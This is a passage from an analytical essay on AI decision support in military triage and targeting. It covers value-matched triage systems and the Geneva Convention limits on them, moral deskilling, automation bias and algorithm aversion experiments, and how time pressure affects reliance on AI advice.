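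Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, found another problem with single-number targets. Even when they designed a system's decisions to match a target ideally, the scores typically fell between 0.3 and 0.5. They switched to describing each person by a probability distribution, which also shows how much the person's choices vary, and comparing it with the system's distribution by a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q, with M as their average:

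divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p / m) over all the options

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a medic takes the option that saves the most lives in 80% of cases. The divergence is 0.07 for a system that does so in 50% of cases, and 0.61 for one that never does. Comparing distributions is better than comparing averages, but a distribution still doesn't record which patients the choices concerned.

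A good profile also takes many questions. Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, but they used far fewer and filled the gaps with statistical smoothing. Some of the apparent mismatch between a person and a system may therefore be measurement error.

### What the trials found

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. After the attribute assessment, participants saw decisions from systems that closely matched their values, baseline systems with no target, and systems chosen to match their values poorly. They then rated their trust in each.

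Participants tended to trust a system more when it matched them more closely. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. The link was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust (0.22² = 0.048).

When participants had to choose between the matched system and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. This is compatible with the 5% figure because a forced choice counts slight and strong preferences equally, and a medic who would rather delegate to neither system still has to pick one.

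Kitware describes the 85% figure in two ways. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives the programme's goal as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the same figures refer to how often people prefer a matched system to a baseline one. The trial measured this preference, so it does not show that medics would delegate 85% of their decisions to AI.

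Cohn and colleagues tested 32 military and civilian medical staff and found that alignment did not significantly predict trust. They then ran another study with shorter scenarios and added estimates of how severe each injury was. In that study, alignment predicted trust when the attribute was saving the most lives, but not when it was patients' future quality of life. After they recalculated the scores by a new method, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but a score that researchers revise after seeing the results needs testing on new participants. Results from McVay and colleagues support the general link between alignment and trust, though for different attributes.

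McVay and colleagues also had people perform triage in virtual reality, where participants could move freely. The researchers report that the written assessment predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, how they tagged them, whom they evacuated and how they reacted to a threat, but give no effect sizes. Accurate predictions would show that the assessment measures something real about a person, but not that a system built from it gives good advice.

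British medics went through similar trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the laboratory measured participants' merit focus, affiliation focus, and concern for the quality and quantity of life, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and decided whether they would delegate to it. They learned that it was an AI only afterwards, so their feelings about machines did not affect their answers. Dstl's March 2026 account gives no results, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reports that analysis was still under way.

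### Why willingness to delegate is not enough

The trials are partly circular. Researchers build a system to make the choices a medic would make, show the medic those choices and ask whether she trusts whoever made them. Nobody tells her what happened to the patients, so she has little to judge by except whether she would have made the same choices.

People without medical knowledge also trust an AI more when it agrees with them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, showed triage recommendations to 263 civilians with no training in medicine or triage. When the AI agreed with them, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. These participants couldn't have known whether their own choices were sound, so their trust was poor evidence of whether the AI's recommendations were. Explanations helped most when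 the AI already agreed with the participants.

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations fitted to a user's own criteria can steer decisions, especially when they are plausible but inaccurate. For example, a medic who cares most about saving the most people might accept a bad recommendation because the system justified it in those terms.

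*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate to an AI system would consider how accurate its beliefs are and what actions are open to it, as well as whether it shares their values. In an invented example, two systems each handle 100 casualties. System A shares a medic's priorities exactly but misjudges the injuries in 20 cases. System B misjudges them in only five, and in ten others makes a defensible choice that she wouldn't have made. A medic who compared only the systems' priorities with her own would choose system A, although system B does what she would have wanted, had she known all the facts, in 85 cases, compared with 80 for system A.

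### Preferences that the law forbids

Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention (I)*, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, provides that "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". It also bans treating anyone worse because of nationality, political opinion or similar criteria. A medic breaks the rule on priority if she treats a comrade before a worse-wounded enemy because he is a comrade. She also breaks it if she favours a soldier from her own platoon over one from another regiment, since a soldier's unit is not a medical reason.

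The example from Adams and colleagues shows how a high alignment score can reward choosing a comrade over an enemy because of group affiliation. The medic in the scenario has instructions to treat American and non-American casualties neutrally. The baseline system cites these instructions and treats the enemy soldier. The matched system treats the comrade because of his "closer group affiliation", and scores 0.9. Treating the comrade first could still be lawful if his internal injuries were more urgent, so a tester who looked only at the choice couldn't tell whether the system had respected the law.

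Merit focus causes the same difficulty. In another scenario from Adams and colleagues, patient A has set off a bomb and is bleeding massively from the abdomen, while patient B, one of his victims, is bleeding moderately from the arm. With a high target for moral judgement, the system treats the victim first because the bomber meant to cause harm. *ALIGN* (2025) similarly demonstrates a system that treats a badly injured thief after the less seriously injured person who tried to stop him. Both show that developers can change a model's priorities. If the bomber were a soldier, though, Article 12 would forbid this change in priorities, and other rules protect wounded civilians.

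Dstl describes affiliation focus as a choice between casualties with comparable injuries. A medic who always treats her own side first in such cases is still giving priority for a non-medical reason, even if the preference looks like a harmless tie-breaker. Starting with the nearest casualty would settle ties without favouring anyone.

The other two attributes mostly concern choices on which medics can reasonably disagree, such as whether to enter a building under fire or leave a stable patient to look for others. Article 12 forbids wilfully leaving the wounded without care, but it doesn't settle which choice is best.

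Cohn and colleagues warn that matching a system to one person can amplify that person's biases, for example by giving patients with severe disabilities lower priority. They want personal values to complement official doctrine, not override it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) notes that someone has to decide which attributes it is acceptable to adjust. A sensible design would first remove every option that medics are forbidden to choose, then apply personal values only to the rest.

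### Where experts legitimately differ

In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek defines difficult decisions as ones where trusted decision-makers disagree and no correct answer exists. Smith and colleagues give the example of a hospital that received more than 200 patients with gunshot wounds after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas. With minimal resources, its small team had to decide quickly whom to treat, and equally competent doctors might have chosen differently.

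A model that hasn't been matched to a medic's priorities can still favor some patients over others. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how language models choose between transplant patients, found that one attribute often dominated a model's preferences, largely regardless of the others. When hard cases depend on someone's priorities, it is reasonable to prefer those of a trained medic who can be held to account over a software default that nobody chose. DARPA also argues that overwhelmed medics currently lack a basis for deciding whether to delegate. Knowing that a system shares their priorities would give them part of that basis.

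This argument leaves open whose values the system should match. Dstl hopes that the principles of an experienced medic could guide other practitioners, but a junior medic may prefer a system whose values resemble her own. A useful trial would give junior medics two systems, one matched to their own values and one matched to those of a respected senior medic. It would then test whether the system they trusted more also made better decisions on cases with a clear answer.

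### Moral skill and responsibility

Even good ethical advice might make people worse at ethical judgement. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this "moral deskilling" in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, and attribute the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. On this view, moral judgement is the skill of noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it, reaching a conclusion and acting on it, and people lose that skill if software regularly does part of this for them. The loss would matter most when the software fails or has no answer, and it could also affect soldiers' judgement in civilian life.

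A second worry is that AI advice dilutes responsibility. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people avoid guilt by treating a decision as partly the machine's. Someone who expects to share the blame has less reason to take care. Responsibility also matters to the people affected. According to *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, many people want to know that whoever was responsible for a relative's death feels regret or did their best, which software can't offer.

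The optimists reply that soldiers often judge badly because they lack time, information and support. Dobos and colleagues cite the Dutch troops at Srebrenica as an example of what can happen when soldiers are poorly equipped. A medic who doesn't have to remember every casualty's condition may have more attention for the hard choices. Both sides assume that people will take notice of the software. Dobos and colleagues question this because machine labels made no detectable difference in their own shoot-or-hold experiment.

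None of the In the Moment trials described here measured whether users' moral judgement changed over time. Cohn and colleagues propose following people for longer, but to study their decision profiles and their trust. To test for deskilling, an armed force could randomly assign trainee officers to two years of exercises with or without ethical support, and regularly test everyone without it. Suppose each test case contains ten morally relevant facts, and testers count how many a trainee raises unprompted. The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

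| | Trained with the system | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, working alone | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| After two years, working alone | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| After two years, using the system | 8.5 | 8.3 |

Both groups improved, so a study that followed only the trainees with the system would have found no deskilling. Comparison with the other group shows that these trainees missed most of the improvement that practice would have given them. They were 0.2 facts ahead with the system running and 1.5 behind without it. If they had reached 8.0 or more when working alone, the system would have served as training. Repeating the tests after a night without sleep would check the optimists' claim that support reduces the damage stress does to judgement.

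To measure diluted responsibility, testers could show participants the same risky option as a recommendation from the system, as a recommendation from a senior officer, or as one unendorsed option on a list. They would record how much each participant checked before accepting it and whom the participant later held responsible. The test needs the senior officer for comparison because soldiers also pass blame up the chain of command. The system would be a special problem only if participants checked less, or accepted less responsibility, than they did with the officer.

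### A test protocol

Testers can begin evaluating ethical guidance with cases that have a clear answer because the law or a nearly unanimous panel rules out every other option. Some cases should involve harm that is lawful but pointless, such as striking the truck at the farmhouse when the cell could easily wait. If users can adjust the system's values, testers should run each case with extreme settings, including a strong preference for the user's own unit. The system passes only if it stays within the acceptable options at every setting.

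The next set contains cases of defensible disagreement and corresponds to the contested set in a legal test. The panel lists every option that a conscientious professional could choose, and the testers don't award extra marks for agreeing with the majority. They check whether the advice stays within the list and explains what each option would sacrifice. They can also usefully swap the nationalities of the people involved, as in the legal tests. A match with the user's own values can count in the system's favour only in these cases.

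Testers should score the reasons separately from the verdicts, with different raters for each, and hide the reasons from those who judge the verdicts. An invented set of 100 recommendations shows what this adds:

| | Sound reasons | Unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable verdict | 70 | 14 |
| Unacceptable verdict | 4 | 12 |

The system gives an acceptable verdict 84% of the time, but its reasons are unsound in one in six of those cases (14 of 84). For example, it may recommend treating a comrade first because he is a comrade, in a case where he is also the more badly hurt. It may well choose wrongly when the injuries are reversed. Testers can check whether a stated reason affects the verdict by changing the fact it relies on. If the system recommends treating patient A because his bleeding is worse, they give patient B the worse bleeding and run the case again.

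Finally, testers should have users work through new cases without the system before they start using it, soon after they stop, and again some months later. They should give the same cases to a comparison group that never used the system. Some of the cases should resemble those on which the system gave bad advice, because users may have learned its mistakes.

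## What experiments show about how soldiers use machine advice

Researchers have begun to measure how often soldiers follow wrong advice and reject right advice. A simple formula shows how much each habit matters.

### From good advice to good decisions

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether the truck by the farmhouse carries a launcher. An analyst gives a first answer, sees the system's answer, and then keeps or changes her own. The result depends on four quantities:

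- p is the share of her first answers that are right.
- a is the share of the system's answers that are right.
- w is how often she follows the system when she was right and it is wrong.
- c is how often she follows the system when she was wrong and it is right.

If the system's errors are independent of hers, and she never changes an answer the system agrees with, then:

joint accuracy = p(1 − (1 − a)w) + (1 − p)ac

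The first term counts the right answers she keeps, and the second counts the wrong answers she corrects. Suppose p is 0.75, a is 0.90, w is 0.20 and c is 0.60 (all invented values). Out of 1,000 trucks, she gets 750 right at first. The system gets 75 of those wrong, and she follows it on 15, which leaves 735. She gets the other 250 wrong at first. The system gets 225 of those right, and she follows it on 135. Her final score is 735 + 135 = 870, or 87%. She does better than she would have alone (75%) but worse than the system alone (90%).

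| Change to the example | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| She never follows wrong advice (w = 0) | 88.5% |
| She follows right advice more often (c = 0.80) | 91.5% |
| She follows all advice (w = 1, c = 1) | 90% |
| The system is right only 70% of the time (a = 0.70) | 81% |

Eliminating automation bias would gain her only 1.5 points, because this system is seldom wrong when she is right. Accepting more of its corrections would gain her three times as much. Resisting wrong advice would matter more with a less accurate system, or with one whose errors lead to wrongful strikes.

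It is a strong assumption that the analyst's and the vision model's errors are independent, because the same tarpaulin may cause both to misidentify a truck. Suppose the model is still right 90% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time on the trucks she gets wrong. Joint accuracy then falls from 87% to 85%. Testers can check whether the errors overlap by recording her answer before she sees the advice.

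### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used this kind of before-and-after design in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five images with no time limit and learned whether each answer was right. They then completed ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. After giving a first answer, participants usually saw advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice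 was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
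| The same, in trials with wrong advice only (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two sets of figures for following wrong advice have different denominators. The 516 and 1,592 appear to include every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the advice was right. About half the advice was wrong, so cadets received wrong advice in roughly 258 trials and followed it in 20, or 7.8%. The same calculation for civilians gives 18.0%. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, which includes only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between participants, gives almost the same rates, with 95% confidence intervals of 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

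Even these rates are lower than w in the formula, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer and agreed with the bad advice. If participants' first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, w would be about 11% for cadets (8.3 / 0.77) and 35% for civilians (18.2 / 0.52). These estimates are rough, since the timed rounds may have been harder than practice, or participants may have improved by then.

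Kahn and colleagues label the last row of the table "algorithm aversion", but the counts suggest that it includes people who were already right. About 258 of the cadets' trials should have involved right advice, so the 229 cases of "aversion" would be 89% of those. Cadets who were right on 77% of the practice images must often have agreed with the advice and had no reason to change their answer. The 44% is therefore not the share of useful corrections that cadets rejected, and can't be used to work out c. This greatly weakens their conclusion that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a first answer can look like distrust of the machine.

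### Was it the training?

Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". However, the experiment did not test the effect of training, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to attend West Point.

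A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, or tried harder. The civilians got 52% right on the practice images, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. A difference between the groups remains after Kahn and colleagues adjust for practice scores. That counts against this explanation, but five practice images are a crude measure of skill. The groups also took part three years apart, and only 44.6% of the cadets whom the course director invited completed the survey.

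Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The civilians in the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. (The paper's text and tables disagree on how often cadets changed their answers overall, giving 6.5% and 14%, so the ratio is more reliable than the levels.) Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Because the cadets responded to a description unrelated to accuracy, a vendor's exaggerated test report could affect them in the same way.

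The civilian data come from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a larger study of 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. In the full sample, people changed their answers more often when they heard the adviser was well tested. Automation bias also followed a pattern similar to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are more confident than they should be. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both the study's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

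This pattern is a reason to worry about short courses. The US Army plans eight hours of instruction for Maven operators, which might teach them enough to trust the software without teaching them to question it. The evidence for this is indirect, and Kahn and colleagues found no significant link between AI background and automation bias in their comparison. A force could test this by giving operators a mix of right and wrong advice before and after the course.

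### Labels on a video

The Australian experiment was closer to a combat decision. In August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners operating a remote weapon, covering a patrol from 500 metres away. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot by clicking a mouse. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

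In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera and approached a friendly soldier. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those from a vision model, which could be right or wrong, and others had none. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it complied with humanitarian law and the rules of engagement.

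The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often participants decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people preferred to trust their own eyes. They add that some participants may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

The trainees often made mistakes when judging by eye. If the published coefficients come from a standard logistic model, as their format suggests, trainees made the correct decision in about 93% of the clearer cabin clips when the person carried a rifle, but in only 29% when the person carried a camera. They usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, so it is hard to argue that the trainees didn't need help. In the clearer clips of people walking past, they were right about 95% of the time, so labels could have helped very little.

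With 81 participants, the trial's non-significant result also doesn't rule out that correct labels helped a great deal or did some harm. In the blurrier cabin clips, the average rate of correct decisions was about 46%. The coefficient for correct labels was 0.14, with a standard error of 0.30, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.73. This corresponds to a rate of correct decisions between 36% and 64%.

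### Why half-wrong advice is a poor test of good advice

In both the American and Australian experiments, the machine's advice was wrong about half the time. This let researchers see many responses to errors without needing thousands of participants. But no force would knowingly field a targeting system with that error rate, and people may treat a more reliable one differently.

With *a* set to 0.50 and the other values unchanged, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 75%, the same as the analyst's accuracy alone. A participant who noticed how often the advice was wrong and started ignoring it would be acting sensibly, though a researcher might record this as aversion.

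A highly reliable system may also produce more automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has less reason to check the next one. The low rates in the West Point study could therefore underestimate how often the same cadets would follow wrong advice from a system they had learned to trust.

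To measure w for a system that is right 90% of the time, testers should show participants advice that is right 90% of the time. They would need 1,000 decisions to get 100 with wrong advice, and more to get 100 with wrong advice in which the participant was right at first. The extra decisions are worth collecting because the result would apply to the system the force intends to field.

### Fewer strikes on a machine's word

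The largest of the three studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online on 2 July. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the project description in University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants in simulated scenarios assess intelligence about a target that comes from either AI or human analysts.

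Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was especially large when the expected civilian harm was high. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the result as strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

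But approving fewer strikes is aversion only if the advice was right. Suppose two groups each review 100 recommendations to strike, of which 60 are sound and 40 are not (all the figures are invented). The group that believes the recommendations come from human officers approves 55 of the sound strikes and 15 of the unsound ones, so it makes 80 correct decisions, counting the 25 unsound strikes it rejects. The group that believes they come from a machine approves ten fewer, for an approval rate of 60%. It makes 90 correct decisions if those ten are all unsound, but only 70 if they are all sound.

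The gap between the groups could also mean that people trust human officers too readily. Even if both sources give the same information, a commander may reasonably want more evidence from an unfamiliar system before approving a strike likely to kill civilians. The experiment is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine, though Shereshevsky says legal scholars often assume, without testing it, that they do. To find out whether the soldiers' caution was justified, researchers would need to decide in advance which strikes in their scenarios were sound.

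### What explanations change

Participants approved fewer strikes on the system's advice than on the human officers', but this difference disappeared when they had more detailed information about the basis for a recommendation. According to the study's abstract, such explanations also promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the system's recommendations.

The benefit of an explanation depends on whether it helps people tell right advice from wrong. Suppose an explanation makes the analyst in the first example follow right advice 80% of the time instead of 60%, but also makes her follow wrong advice 40% of the time instead of 20%. If the system is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises from 87% to 90%. If the system is right 70% of the time, her accuracy falls from 81% to 80%. She accepts more advice in both cases, so the explanation would seem to help in both if a study measured only acceptance.

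Hood (2023), in a study for the US National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when the AI gave more explainable recommendations. People who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms, while those who didn't were significantly more likely to accept recommendations when the AI presented them differently each time. Because acceptance can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice, a gain in accuracy is better evidence that the AI helps than a rise in approvals.

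According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs against automation bias get people to question the output and verify it independently. The research also found that explanations can encourage misplaced trust when they are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort. For the truck, the system could show the original image and intercepted radio call side by side, so that the analyst can check whether they concern the same vehicle. A paragraph stating that the system is "highly confident because of multiple indicators" gives her nothing to check. Testers should attach explanations to both right and wrong recommendations, and see whether they help the analyst catch more of the errors.

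### What senior officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They were more senior than cadets and trainees, and closer to commanding a headquarters. Most were aged between 36 and 55. He used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people descriptions that vary in several ways at once and work out how much each feature affects their answers.

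The officers read about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally capable opponent. Each officer gave nine versions of this scenario a trust rating from one to five, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The versions differed in the technology's platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties, friendly lives saved, contribution to the mission, regulation and use by other countries.

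Trust averaged 0.70 for technology with the highest precision, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the lowest. The 0.11 gap between highest and lowest is a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. Officers rated AI higher for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes. They preferred some human control to full autonomy, and international regulation increased their trust.

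Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The officers did distinguish sensibly between the descriptions, but they were stating an attitude, and nobody gave them advice to follow or reject. An officer can rate a less precise system lower and still accept its recommendation when tired. Lushenko also warns that trust can amount to over-reliance, and that military culture may influence what subordinates are willing to adopt.

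The survey also gave officers information on each system's precision and the harm it had done. In a real headquarters, they might have only a supplier's briefing. If officers base their trust on stated precision, as these did, that figure has to come from tests that resemble the system's actual use.

### Why reports from war look different

In the experiments, soldiers were fairly sceptical of machines, but some reports from the war in Gaza describe personnel approving a machine's recommendations with almost no review. Responsible Statecraft summarises an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. According to the magazine's military sources, personnel ignored a false-positive rate of 10% and used unguided bombs on people's homes despite the greater danger to civilians.

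Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think early reports that operators had only seconds to approve a Lavender target were probably incorrect. In their view, the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. Even if every detail of the +972 account were accurate, it could be consistent with the experiments, because the conditions were very different.

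One difference is how easily people could check the advice. A cadet could compare an aircraft's tail with a guide, and an Australian trainee could look at what a person was carrying. An operator can't judge at a glance a score of 87 derived from months of surveillance data. Unless they have time to examine the underlying intelligence, they may approve or reject the score based on how much they trust the system.

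The stakes in the experiments were also hypothetical. Nobody would die if a participant approved a strike or let a militant escape. Real consequences could make people more careful, but fear of letting an enemy get away could also make them approve more strikes. The Israeli results on civilian harm suggest that soldiers think about the stakes even in a simulation, but those results can't show how they would act in a war after a recent attack on their country.

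Participants also decided alone, usually only a few times, with no commander waiting for targets. An operator in a real campaign might review hundreds of recommendations under orders that already allow a 10% error rate. If that operator approves almost everything, the cause may be policy more than psychological bias. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about standard procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies. More operator training would do little to correct such policies.

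The West Point and Australian researchers knew the right answers, but reports from war often describe how quickly or how often people approved recommendations without establishing which approvals were mistaken. Rejecting the machine's output isn't always safer. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

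A trial could separate some of these causes. Testers would give every cell the same mix of right and wrong recommendations, with the correct answers fixed in advance. Half the cells, chosen at random, would have a commander who asked for a set number of targets each hour. The other half would have a commander who asked only for sound decisions. Within each half, some cells would see the evidence behind each recommendation and others would see only a score. If wrong approvals rose mainly under the commanders who set hourly numbers, the force should change its orders before it redesigns the screen. The trial should also include targets and civilians that the system fails to flag, because none of the three experiments measured what soldiers miss when the machine doesn't prompt them.

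## What time pressure changes

People use "time pressure" to mean several things, including an hourly quota of targets, a target that is about to leave, incoming fire and a third night without sleep. Any of these can make a person check less, but they need different tests and remedies.

A deadline limits the time for a single decision, such as the ten minutes before a truck leaves a farmhouse. A long queue of targets can leave only a minute or two for each, even if none is urgent. Danger brings fear, which can narrow attention even when there is plenty of time. Fatigue builds up over hours or days and remains after a deadline has passed.

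In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish inherent time pressure, which comes from outside, from induced time pressure, which comes from a force's own orders. A nuclear missile usually lands within 30 minutes of launch, and nobody can change that. But a commander could use a new order to end the kind of pressure described by one of the anonymous Israeli sources the paper cites, who said that superiors judged targeting staff by how many targets they generated.

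A laboratory can reproduce a deadline with a countdown clock, a queue by giving people hundreds of cases, and fatigue by testing them after a night awake, although the last two are expensive. Danger is the hardest to reproduce because volunteers know they are safe, but simulators can still cause real stress. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient. Under high stress, they still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but they communicated less well, remembered less about the case and got lower ratings for overall performance.

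### Three jobs in the same seconds

An analyst who receives advice has to form her own view, read the advice and check it. Suppose these steps take 25, 10 and 25 seconds for one image of the truck (invented figures). In a minute she can do all three, but in 35 seconds she has to leave one out. If she doesn't form her own view, she starts from the machine's answer and may look mainly for evidence that supports it. If she doesn't check the advice and it differs from her own answer, she has to choose between them without any new evidence.

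Haste can therefore make people rely too much on advice they see before answering, or too little on advice they see afterwards. Both are forms of anchoring on the first answer.

In the earlier planning example, checking used up part of the time saved, but it can also use up all of it. Amoroso and colleagues discuss proposals to use AI to detect missile launches sooner, so that leaders have longer to decide. Because even a rare false alarm could be catastrophic, officers would have to verify the AI's output. If, as a hypothetical example, the software gave its warning two minutes sooner but added three minutes of checking, leaders would have one minute less to decide.

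### Experiments that change the clock

The most detailed recent experiment comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 specialists to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each specialist judged 20 images without AI help, then again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both sessions, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

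| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right judgements that became wrong in line with the AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI reduced the average error, and the specialists relied on it more with a countdown (p = 0.017). The last two rows concern whether the share of tumour cells was above or below 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Harmful switches were no more common with the countdown, but the errors in those cases were larger. With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

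Average error can also fall while decisions get worse. The specialists' estimates were closer to the truth on average, but their decisions at the 25% threshold did not improve. Across both conditions, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, rightly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38.

The rise in reliance may be partly an artefact. The measure compares two estimates made weeks apart and ignores the direction of the change, so hurried, less consistent estimates can raise it even if nobody pays more attention to the AI. A regression that accounts for direction also gave the AI more weight under the countdown (0.48 against 0.41). But a hasty first estimate is a poorer guide to the second, which could produce the same pattern. A control group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much estimates change anyway.

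Other researchers have varied the time before or after the advice, using people who were not experts in the task. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Rastogi and colleagues showed participants an AI prediction at the start of a task about student performance. Participants with more time were more likely to adjust their answers far enough away from a wrong prediction. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants answered before they saw the advice. They were more likely to follow it when they had more time after seeing it. The effect of extra time before the advice depended on the task.

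These seemingly contradictory findings both fit the idea that people in a hurry stick with whichever answer came first. Hou and colleagues summarise the research differently, saying that enough time after the advice makes people less likely to follow it blindly. Both accounts could be true if people use the extra time to accept more right advice and less wrong advice. Researchers can only find out by reporting separately how often people follow right and wrong advice, because a single rate combines the two.

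In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure answered significantly faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before answering rather than afterwards. Over-reliance on advice shown afterwards rose marginally under pressure.

### Experiments with one fixed limit

Emergency doctors resemble members of a targeting cell more closely than people solving puzzles do, because they train to make urgent decisions with lives at stake. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 medical providers from six American health systems on 12 simulated cases of injured children. Participants listened to a report lasting about a minute and a half, then had 30 seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed blood or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI support. In others a display organised the facts as they came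 in, and in the rest it also made recommendations, 75% of which were right.

Recommendations raised the odds of a right decision by a factor of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). People were right about 56% of the time unaided, and between 64% and 68% of the time with the full display, depending on when they answered. The display without recommendations had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98).

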